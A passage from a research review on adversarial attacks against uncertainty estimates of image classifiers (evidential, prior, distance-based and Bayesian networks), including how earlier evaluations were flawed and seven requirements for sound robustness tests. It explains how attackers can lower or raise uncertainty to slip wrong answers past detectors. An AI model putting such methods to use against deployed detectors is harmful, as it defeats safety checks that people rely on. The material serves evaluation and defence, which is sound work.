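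An evaluator can tell which situation applies by testing the estimator before attacking it. Adding label noise to the training set should mainly raise the aleatoric estimate, and removing training images should mainly raise the epistemic one. Wimmer and colleagues note that noise can also make the task harder to learn, so a small rise in the epistemic estimate after adding noise is not necessarily a failure. If the estimator passes both tests and a selective attack then moves one estimate while keeping the other within a tight tolerance, the attack has broken a separation that existed. The softmax output and Mahalanobis distance that Mucsányi and colleagues paired were nearly unrelated on clean images, so they would be a better target for this experiment than an ensemble's mutual information.

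## Attacks on networks that report uncertainty in a single pass

Dropout networks, ensembles and sampled Bayesian models estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several predictions for the same input. Single-pass models estimate it from one run of one network. Dirichlet-based networks output an amount of evidence for each class, and distance-based networks measure how far an input lies from the classes in the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several distance-based networks among the best methods for OOD detection. Single-pass models take much less computation to run. They also take less computation to attack, because the attacker needs only one network's gradient at each step.

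### Evidence for each class

A Dirichlet-based network outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$, the concentration parameter, for each of the $K$ classes. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible vector of class probabilities is. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the concentration parameters, then

$$\text{mean prediction: } \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{vacuity: } U = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}.$$

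One can read $\alpha_k$ roughly as a count of examples that support class $k$. With two classes, the outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) have the same mean prediction, (0.5, 0.5), and therefore the same confidence score and total uncertainty. But their vacuities are 0.02 and 1, respectively. In terms of coin tosses, (50, 50) corresponds to a coin that has landed on each side about 50 times, and (1, 1) to a coin that nobody has tossed.

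Mutual information has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, so it needs no sampling either. It is 0.007 bits for (50, 50) and 0.28 bits for (1, 1). The output (1, 1) makes every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, and Wimmer and colleagues used this case to criticise mutual information. Vacuity is highest for this output.

Researchers train single-pass networks in several ways. Evidential networks add 1 to a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, so their vacuity cannot exceed 1. Prior networks also train on images from outside the task and learn to output little evidence for them. Posterior networks estimate how common an input's features are in the training data. Distilled networks learn to reproduce the spread of an ensemble's predictions.

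### An exact gradient

The concentration parameters are usually a simple function of the logits, such as the exponential, as *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) sets out in its account of evidential learning. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the mean prediction is the ordinary softmax output. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but multiplies all the evidence. Raising both logits by 3.9, for example, turns (1, 1) into (50, 50). An attack on the confidence score has no control over this common shift, whereas an attack on vacuity can use it directly:

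$$\nabla_x \ln U = -\sum_k \bar p_k\, \nabla_x z_k .$$

The attacker can compute this gradient exactly with one forward and one backward pass. Against MC dropout, Ledda and colleagues averaged 30 runs at each of 150 steps, or 4,500 runs per image, and the averages still contained random noise. A single-pass model has no such noise, and the perturbation doesn't have to overcome disagreement between networks.

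### Attacks on four Dirichlet-based models

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020), the main study of these attacks, used PGD to attack an evidential, a prior, a posterior and a distilled network. In the test on colour photographs, the networks had been trained on the CIFAR-10 classes and had to flag photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. One attack altered only the CIFAR-10 images, raising the networks' uncertainty about them, and the other altered only the house numbers, lowering it.

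The attacks targeted either $\alpha_0$ or the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. Differential entropy also depends on how the evidence is divided between the classes. Outputs of (50, 50) and (99, 1) have the same $\alpha_0$, but their differential entropies are −1.6 and −3.6 nats.

The table gives the AUROC for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The attacked columns use a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about two intensity levels per pixel value if spread evenly.

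| Network | Differential entropy: clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | House numbers attacked | $\alpha_0$: clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | House numbers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Prior | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Distilled | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Evidential | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

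Every attack lowered the AUROC below 0.5, so on average the networks assigned higher uncertainty to the familiar images than to the unfamiliar ones. Attacking mutual information had a similar effect, although for the posterior network the size of the effect depended on the direction of the attack. Lowering the mutual information of house numbers reduced the network's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.09, while raising that of CIFAR-10 images reduced it only to 0.51.

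The prior network was a poor detector even before the attack, with an AUROC of 0.48 in Kopetzki and colleagues' tests. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) had reported 0.98 for the same pair of datasets, using mutual information. Both groups used the same type of image network and the same extra training images, but Malinin and Gales set a much higher target for the evidence on familiar images, which may explain part of the gap. We can therefore learn little from the attack results about a well-trained prior network.

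In a test on electric-motor measurements, an attack meant to lower the posterior network's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs reduced its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.27 at a budget of 0.5, but at a budget of 4 the AUROC rose to 0.995. The rise can't be real robustness, because the larger budget also allows every perturbation within the smaller one, so the best attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. PGD probably overshot into a region far from the training data.

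Ordinary PGD attacks, which targeted the label and ignored uncertainty, also made the uncertainty estimates useless for finding errors. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well high certainty identifies correct answers. At a budget of 0.5, the posterior network still classified 13.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so random scores would give an area of about 0.13. Differential entropy gave 0.08, worse than random. In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues add that adversarial training had only a minor effect.

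### Keeping the uncertainty unchanged

To get a wrong answer past a detector, an attacker only has to keep the uncertainty at the level of an ordinary image, not minimise it. Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to output less evidence for attacked images, then tested them against this kind of attack.

For a clean CIFAR-10 image, the training target was a concentration parameter of 101 for the right class and 1 for each of the other nine, which gives a vacuity of 10/110, or 0.09. For an attacked image, the target was 2 for the right class and 1 for each of the others, for a vacuity of 0.91. The network thus learned to give the right answer for both, but with much less evidence for the attacked image.

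The attack swapped the probabilities of the two most likely classes and left the others unchanged. It took up to 1,000 PGD steps and could change each pixel value by up to 30 intensity levels, nearly four times the largest budget that Ledda and colleagues used. The detector rejected images with high mutual information.

Malinin and Gales counted an attack as successful only if it changed the answer and passed the detector. They set the detector's threshold so that the share of clean images it rejected equalled the share of successful attacks. If an attack always changes the answer and the detector can't distinguish attacked images from clean ones, this share is 0.5. It reached 0.5 for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and MC dropout, but only 0.25 for the prior network after 1,000 steps. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100. Attacks computed on a separately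 trained copy of the prior network failed completely.

A rate of 0.25 still means rejecting a quarter of all clean images while a quarter of the attacks succeed. It is also only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the attack optimised the mean prediction but not the mutual information. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes the evidence but not the mean prediction. Malinin and Gales also tried matching the whole Dirichlet distribution, but this attack was weaker. They suggest that distributions concentrated on different classes overlap too little for the optimisation to work well. An attacker could avoid that problem by optimising the mean prediction while penalising changes in mutual information.

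### Distance to the nearest class centre

DUQ, which Zeng and colleagues attacked through its output probabilities, learns a centre $e_c$ for each class in the space of the network's internal features. For an input with features $f(x)$, the similarity to class $c$ is

$$k_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-e_c\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. DUQ predicts the class with the nearest centre and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. If $\sigma = 1$, an input at a distance of 2 has a similarity of 0.14. An attacker who reduces the distance to 0.5 raises the similarity to 0.88.

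Ledda and colleagues attacked this distance directly, using PGD to move an input's features towards a class centre. If the target is the nearest centre, the prediction stays the same and the attacker needs no label. Moving the features towards another class's centre changes the prediction and eventually lowers the uncertainty too, so the attacker doesn't need a separate objective for uncertainty.

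Ledda and colleagues tested DUQ on CIFAR-10 and on the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images they had used for dropout and ensembles. Small perturbations of the unfamiliar images quickly worsened the uncertainty estimates. At larger perturbation budgets, however, accuracy did not fall to zero as DUQ rejected more images. They suggest that unfamiliar images start so far from every class centre that an attacker has difficulty bringing them close.

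The attack's settings may be a simpler explanation for DUQ's remaining robustness. The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.6/255, from its starting point. If it started from the original image, it could not use most of the largest budget of 8/255. The attacks on dropout and ensembles had no such limit. A longer attack on DUQ would show whether this robustness is real.

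Distance-based models can also fail without an attacker. A network may discard features that do not help separate the training classes, and so place an unfamiliar input near a class centre. Charpentier (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*, tested constraints that roughly preserve the distances between inputs in feature space. The constraints reduced this collapse and improved OOD detection on simple datasets, but did not significantly improve it on harder ones and sometimes lowered accuracy on shifted data.

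Such constraints should also limit an attacker. If the features can move at most $L$ times as far as the input, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can bring the features at most $L\varepsilon$ closer to a centre. With $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a distance of 6 cannot fall below 5. Charpentier did not test the constraints against attacks on the distance.

### Tests of evidential networks since 2025

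Recent work on evidential networks has mostly tested whether their uncertainty rises when an attack changes the label. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attacked a CIFAR-100 network with FGSM. The network reported higher vacuity on attacked images when it was trained with a heavier penalty on evidence for wrong classes. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a detector for attacks on cameras and other vision sensors, found higher entropy on several kinds of attacked images, including those made with FGSM and PGD.

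A rise in uncertainty under FGSM is weak evidence of robustness. In Kopetzki and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, differential entropy detected FGSM attacks at a budget of 1 better than chance (0.5) on all four networks, with scores between 0.63 and 0.70. Against PGD, the scores fell below chance, to between 0.33 and 0.49, although neither attack was designed to lower the uncertainty.

*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026) addresses the over-confident errors that evidential networks make on perturbed images. Its method, C-EDL, needs no retraining. It alters an input in several ways that should not change its label, runs the network on each version and measures how much the outputs conflict. When the conflict is high, C-EDL reduces the evidence, which raises the uncertainty.

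Fewer over-confident errors would show that C-EDL helps against attacks on the label. Testing the uncertainty estimate itself requires an attacker who lowers vacuity and conflict together. Because C-EDL processes altered versions of the input instead of using a single pass, that attacker would have to find one perturbation that works on all of them, much as an attack on an ensemble has to make every member agree.

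*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a similar detector against an attacker of this kind. The detector scores how consistent a network's decision is when the input changes slightly. Against ordinary PGD, this score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 on 14 models, while the confidence score reached at most 0.37. When the attacker also optimised for consistency, detection collapsed, but the attack also changed the label much less often. An attacker who doesn't need a wrong answer would not face this trade-off. C-EDL might behave differently, because it alters the input in other ways and combines the conflict with the evidence.

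*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* instead applies adversarial training to evidential networks, with the aim of making selective prediction robust.

### Evidential regression

In regression, an evidential network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances of the answer. The prediction is $\gamma$. For $\alpha > 1$, the two kinds of uncertainty are

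$$\text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

The number $\nu$ acts as a count of observations that support the predicted mean. If $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, the aleatoric variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 1. An attacker who raised $\nu$ to 20 would lower the epistemic variance to 0.1 without changing the prediction or the aleatoric variance. Such a selective attack is hard to carry out on the entropy split. But the four outputs share internal features, so a perturbation would probably change all of them to some extent.

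The training labels do not determine how the network should divide the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The probability it gives to a label depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, which equals 6 for $\beta = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, and also for $\beta = 5.71$ and $\nu = 20$. Both settings fit the labels equally well and have a total variance of 3, but the epistemic variance is 1 in the first and 0.14 in the second. An extra penalty term in training determines which setting the network learns. An attacker could therefore move the network from one setting to the other without changing how well it predicts, and no one could tell which division was right from a test set with one label per input.

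*A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) cites several revisions of evidential regression, but no published attack appears to target its aleatoric or epistemic variance. Such an attack would be simple, since each variance is an exact function of the network's outputs from a single forward pass.

### Whether the evidence reflects lack of knowledge

The problem with labels also affects evidential classifiers. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that minimising a loss on ordinary labels does not train a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

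The squared-error loss of evidential networks shows why. Averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, the loss for a one-hot label $y$ is

$$\|y - \bar p\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{\alpha_0+1}\sum_k \bar p_k(1-\bar p_k).$$

The outputs (8, 2) and (800, 200) have the same mean prediction, so the left-hand term is the same for both. The right-hand term is 0.029 for (8, 2) and 0.0003 for (800, 200). More evidence therefore always lowers the loss, whether the training set contains ten similar examples or ten thousand. Designers add a penalty to stop the evidence from growing without limit, so the vacuity depends partly on the strength of that penalty.

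Prior networks have a related problem. Malinin and Gales show that the training loss drives $\alpha_0$ on familiar inputs towards a constant that the designer chooses. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero as the designer collects more data, but with a constant of 110 for ten classes, the vacuity stays near 0.09. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) lists this failure among several theoretical faults of evidential methods.

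One reply is that an estimate can be useful without faithfully measuring ignorance. OOD detection needs only a score that is higher for unfamiliar inputs, and prior networks learn such a score from examples. But the learned score is not always higher for unfamiliar inputs. Nandy, Hsu and Lee found that prior networks often cannot distinguish ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On clean data, the evidential network of Kopetzki and colleagues output more evidence for Japanese characters than for the digits it had trained on, with an AUROC of 0.36.

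Another reply, proposed in the 2024 critique, is to train several models on resampled data and then teach one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. The evidence then reflects how much the predictions depend on the particular training set. This method outperformed existing ones on practical tasks. Posterior networks instead tie the evidence to the density of the training data.

These replies affect how to interpret a successful attack. If an attacker lowers the vacuity of an ordinary evidential network, any system that relies on vacuity is at risk, but it may never have measured the network's lack of knowledge. If the same attack succeeded on a network that had learned to predict how much resampled models disagree, it would be better evidence that an attacker can hide epistemic uncertainty.

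The size of the change can also be misleading because it depends on the designer's target evidence. Suppose a designer raises the target for the right class from 101 to 1,001. With ten classes, the vacuity of a familiar image falls from 0.09 to 0.01, so an attack that doubles vacuity adds 0.09 with the lower target and 0.01 with the higher one. Comparing how many inputs cross each system's own rejection threshold would avoid this problem.

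## How these attacks change the testing of uncertainty-based defences

Uncertainty estimates can serve as a defence against ordinary adversarial attacks. A detector rejects any input whose uncertainty is above a threshold, on the theory that perturbing an input raises the network's uncertainty. Researchers proposed such detectors in 2017, and the first tests looked promising, but most of the attacks in those tests aimed only to change the label. The detectors gave much less protection when the attacker also tried to keep the uncertainty low.

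### The first dropout detector

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image away from natural ones, into a region where dropout runs disagree. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout on and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. The table gives the share of attacked images whose variance was higher than the original's.

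| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Many small steps, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many small steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The attack did not target uncertainty, yet the variance rose for only 4.0% of the CIFAR-10 images, which contradicts the theory. The attack probably moved the images past the peak in variance near the class boundary, into a region where the runs agree on the wrong class.

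Feinman and colleagues' main results come from a detector that combined the variance with a second score, which measures how close an image's internal features are to those of training images from the predicted class. The detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. It reached 0.95 against the attack that continued past the boundary on CIFAR-10, but the second score probably accounts for most of that result, since it changed in the expected direction for 98.8% of the images.

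### The detector against an attacker who knows about it

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors, including this detector without its second score. Against FGSM and JSMA on MNIST, dropout variance caught 96% of the adversarial images and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean ones. Against their own stronger attack, which was not designed to evade the detector, dropout variance caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

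Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their objective, which mixed quantities of very different sizes, so the optimiser made little progress. They revised the objective to produce the same wrong answer under many dropout patterns, and the new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

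The detector did make the attack harder. On MNIST, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the perturbation was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only one of the ten defences that was not "completely broken".

Hiding the weights from the attacker did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner computed perturbations on one dropout network and tried them on another, trained on different MNIST images. The perturbations worked 90% of the time, and 98% when made 15% larger.

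### Choosing a better measure

Smith and Gal thought the choice of uncertainty measure might explain some failures. They tested a dropout network that distinguished cats from dogs, using 20 dropout runs per image. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise. The table gives the detector's AUROC when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to five intensity levels.

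| Attack | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM type, one step | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Basic iterative method, similar to PGD | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Iterative method with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

Total uncertainty was far worse than chance at detecting the iterative attacks, because the network was more certain about the adversarial images than about the other images. Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful. A defender could instead reverse the rule and reject inputs with unusually low total uncertainty, which would turn an AUROC of 0.07 into 0.93. An attacker who knew this could stop closer to the class boundary, where total uncertainty is higher.

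The best measure also depends on the attack. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that total and aleatoric measures detected FGSM images best, while epistemic measures did best against PGD. A defender who has to choose a measure in advance does not know which attack will be used.

Smith and Gal generated images from a two-dimensional map of handwritten digits and found regions far from any training digit where the dropout network confidently classified nonsense. They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. Combining several dropout networks from different random starts removed some of these regions, but Smith and Gal suggested that attackers could search for the remaining ones.

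### Wrong, confident and certain

One research group changed its assessment within about a year. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) studied Gaussian process classifiers, a type of Bayesian model, and reported that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial inputs in many cases. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) then looked for the smallest perturbation that made such a classifier wrong with confidence above 0.95 and uncertainty no higher than for the original input.

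The search produced a wrong answer for every input, although the confidence was often just short of the target, at about 0.948. Adding the condition on uncertainty increased the average perturbation size only slightly, from 0.029 to 0.030 on the task of telling a 3 from an 8 and from 0.006 to 0.008 on spam emails.

These inputs also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which had not been used in the search. The Bayesian networks misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues also made adversarial inputs with Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network. On those inputs, uncertainty was high for wrong answers and low for right ones, as the detectors assume. A detector tested only on the Carlini and Wagner inputs would therefore have looked effective.

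The experiment shows that a model can have low uncertainty on adversarial inputs. All five tasks had only two classes, and the Gaussian process was trained on only 750 examples, so the results do not establish how easily such inputs transfer between large models.

### The argument that Bayesian networks resist gradient attacks

Other researchers argued that a Bayesian network can withstand the attack itself, without a detector. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical reason for a very large network with unlimited training data. They assumed that the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all inputs, as photographs are thought to.

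A fully trained network in this limit has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so its loss cannot rise along the surface. Any gradient must point straight off it, in a direction about which the data contain no information. For every network whose loss rises in such a direction, there is another that fits the data equally well and whose loss falls. The posterior gives both the same weight, and the gradients cancel:

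$$\mathbb{E}_{w \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0 .$$

Each single network can still be easy to attack. The claim is that the gradients FGSM and PGD use cancel out when averaged over the posterior, which leaves these attacks no direction in which to change the input.

Carbone and colleagues stated their assumptions, which include an exact posterior and a prior that favours no parameters over others. They expected the cancellation to protect real networks considerably as well, and their experiments seemed to confirm this. On MNIST, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) reportedly kept 96% accuracy under FGSM and 97% under PGD.

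In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved, for data on a flat surface, a step that the earlier work had only conjectured. They also reported that Bayesian networks were more robust than ordinary ones to attacks that do not use gradients. They did not extend the claim to detection, and noted that suitable attacks easily fool detectors based on Bayesian uncertainty.

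The theorem's protection of the loss does not extend to the uncertainty estimate. Suppose two networks both give the right class a margin of 3 over the wrong one, so each assigns the right class a probability of 0.95. Moving a distance $t$ off the surface raises one margin to $3+t$ and lowers the other to $3-t$. At the starting point, the two gradients of the loss cancel exactly. At $t = 6$, the averaged probability of the right class is still 0.52, so the predicted label is unchanged, but the mutual information has risen from 0 to 0.86 bits. An under-confidence attack can therefore exploit the same disagreement that cancels the gradients. As with any ensemble in full agreement, the attacker would have to start from a random point nearby.

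### Errors in the earlier experiments

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues re-examined the evidence that Bayesian networks are robust by running the published code. They found errors in the experiments behind the theorem, and in those of two other papers, that weakened the attacks or distorted the comparison. They did not dispute the theorem itself.

In the code of Carbone and colleagues, the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the system's output is the averaged prediction. The attack that raises the average loss most can fail to change the system's answer. Suppose ten networks each give the right one of two classes a probability of 0.9. An attack could lower one network's probability to $10^{-9}$ and leave the others unchanged. The average loss rises to 2.17, but the averaged probability is still 0.81 and the answer is right. It could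 instead lower all ten probabilities to 0.2, which makes the answer wrong but gives an average loss of only 1.61. Maximising the average loss would therefore lead to the first result.

The networks also had very large logits, which caused numerical overflow and gradients of exactly zero on many images. Finally, the code applied the softmax function twice. The second softmax reduces a probability of 1 for one of ten classes to 0.23, so the attack works with a low probability even when the network's prediction is certain, and the loss becomes much flatter.

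The table shows the accuracy that Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. reported on MNIST, and the accuracy that Feng et al. measured after correcting these errors.

| Network and attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The reported accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM for both networks, even though PGD is the stronger attack. This is a typical warning sign of gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong only because its gradients mislead the attack. Much of the masking here came from the evaluation code.

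Smith and Gal's cat and dog experiment had a different mix of problems. During testing, the code let the network use statistics from each batch of images. Because clean, noisy and adversarial images arrived in separate batches, those statistics could reveal which kind of image a batch contained. A scaling error also destroyed most of the information in the noisy images, so the network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them. Since the noisy images counted as inputs to accept, this made mutual information look like a better detector than it was. The attack also had the double softmax problem.

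With these errors corrected, neither mutual information nor total uncertainty did better than chance, even against an attack that targeted only the label. Feng and colleagues plotted accuracy–rejection curves instead of computing AUROC, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but accuracy stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a training method that adds a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their evaluation was similarly flawed because it attacked a single randomly drawn network instead of the average and used PGD steps thousands of times larger than the perturbation budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.16$ on MNIST, the corrected PGD attack reduced accuracy to 4.2%, compared with 11.4% for the original attack.

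### Four kinds of Bayesian network under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: HMC, MC dropout, and two forms of variational inference. HMC is the most faithful to the true posterior. The older form of variational inference, weight-space, approximates the distribution of the network's weights, while the newer function-space form fits the distribution of its outputs. The attacks used ten sampled networks at each of 40 steps, and the evaluation used 100 sampled networks. The attack budgets were the standard 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

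Bayesian training did not stop attacks from changing the predicted label. On MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of all four kinds of small Bayesian convolutional network from over 99% to between 0.5% and 0.6%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was between 4.2% and 5.3% for the Bayesian networks and 4.7% for an ordinary one.

To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rejected those with the highest total uncertainty. To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, they mixed familiar images with images from another dataset and attacked only the unfamiliar ones, to lower their uncertainty. They summarised each accuracy–rejection curve by its average height, which is called the average selective accuracy.

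This number needs a scale. Suppose the network is right on every clean or familiar image and wrong on every other one. In the worst case, the system rejects all the right answers first. After it has rejected a share $r$ of the inputs, its accuracy is $(0.5-r)/(1-r)$ until no right answers remain, and the average over all rejection rates is

$$\int_0^{0.5} \frac{0.5-r}{1-r}\,dr = \frac{1-\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.15 .$$

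A perfect detector scores about 0.85 and random rejection 0.5. Feng and colleagues give limits of 0.125 and 0.875, which would be right if the curves were straight lines.

The table's adversarial-input columns use FGSM on the label, then a two-stage attack that changes the label and then lowers the total uncertainty. All values are percentages.

| Dataset and inference method | Adversarial inputs, FGSM | Adversarial inputs, two-stage | OOD, clean | OOD, FGSM | OOD, PGD |
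|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 61.0 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, MC dropout | 83.3 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 55.2 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, weight-space | 75.0 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 48.2 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 75.3 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, weight-space | 82.4 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 73.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 78.2 | 15.2 |

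Three of the FGSM scores exceed 85% because FGSM leaves some answers right.

On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced OOD detection to the lowest possible score. The systems rejected essentially every familiar image before any unfamiliar one. FGSM barely affected the same networks, so a researcher who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the detectors were robust.

HMC is the exception, scoring 60.2% on MNIST, well above chance, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, it scored 41.3%, and its OOD scores under PGD were slightly below chance on both datasets. A more faithful posterior may give some protection, or the attack may have needed more steps or samples to succeed fully. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

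Attacks did not always need to target uncertainty. With MC dropout on MNIST, PGD aimed only at the label reduced the score to 24.6%, compared with 27.3% for the two-stage attack, so the two-stage attack did not find the best perturbations.

All the attacks on uncertainty targeted total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues did not attack mutual information directly or try to raise uncertainty on familiar images.

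### What a sound test has to include

The failures in these experiments suggest seven requirements for anyone who claims that an uncertainty estimate is robust.

1. Attack the exact number that the defence uses, with the same kind of sampling. If a detector compares mutual information over 30 dropout runs with a threshold, the attack has to lower that mutual information over fresh dropout runs. Random parts of the network must stay switched on during the attack, and normalisation layers must stay fixed.

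2. Test both directions, and each component of the uncertainty. An estimate that is hard to lower may be easy to raise, and the difference between the two extremes is the uncertainty span. Total uncertainty can also stay constant while its epistemic part disappears, so a test of the total does not cover a system that relies on mutual information.

3. Include attacks that do not try to change the label. An attacker who only wants to make an existing mistake look reliable does not have to cross a class boundary, which is why Ledda and colleagues' stabilising attack was so effective.

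4. Fix the rejection threshold on clean data before the attack. A hospital cannot adjust its threshold after learning which scans an attacker has altered. The test should also report how many clean inputs the threshold rejects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of them while rejecting 1% of the clean ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

5. Report accuracy–rejection curves or AUROC over a range of budgets, along with the results at the fixed threshold. A single budget may lie just below the point where the defence collapses. The largest budget should be big enough to break any model, because a defence that survives even that has probably defeated the attack's optimiser and not the attacker.

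6. Check that the attack has converged. More steps, more random starts or more sampled networks should not make it noticeably stronger. Damage should never shrink as the budget grows, as it did when Kopetzki and colleagues attacked a posterior network. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt shows that a fully informed attack can also fail because of a poor objective.

7. Rule out gradient masking. The evaluator can compute perturbations on a different network and transfer them, or use a search that needs no gradients. If either does more damage than the direct attack, the gradients were misleading. Feng and colleagues noticed shrinking gradients when they attacked Smith and Gal's network. They therefore computed a perturbation with dropout switched off and used it as the starting point for an attack on the uncertainty, which reduced accuracy to 2% and fooled the detector.

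Some of these checks take a lot of computation, particularly for ensembles. The main objection to the list is that few real attackers know the weights and sampling procedure of the system they want to fool. A company might reasonably accept a detector that stops only attackers without this knowledge, but it would have to say so. Carlini and Wagner's transfer results also suggest that secrecy alone offers limited protection.

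### Two recent claims

Research published in 2025 still relied on weaker tests. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Oxford Brookes University, proposes a network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", instead of a probability to each class. These beliefs imply a range of probabilities for the predicted class, and the width of that range is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The thesis reports better robustness than traditional approaches.

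One of its experiments applies FGSM to MNIST digits and compares the confidence scores of the new network with those of an ordinary one. The experiment partly meets the fifth requirement because it uses more than one budget, but the largest is 0.05, a sixth of what Feng and colleagues used on the same dataset. It meets none of the other requirements. FGSM pushes towards a wrong label and does not look for inputs that narrow the range of probabilities. It takes a single step, so there is no convergence to check, and a failed attack could just as well be due to masked gradients. The confidence scores also do not show which inputs a fixed threshold on the width of the range would reject.

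*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) comes a little closer, meeting half of the first requirement. Its FGSM test measured vacuity, the network's own uncertainty estimate, but did not attack it. Like Manchingal's experiment, the test cannot distinguish a robust estimate from one that withstands only weak attacks. In Feng and colleagues' OOD test, for example, the function-space network on CIFAR-10 would have passed an FGSM test with 78.2% but failed a PGD test with 15.2%.

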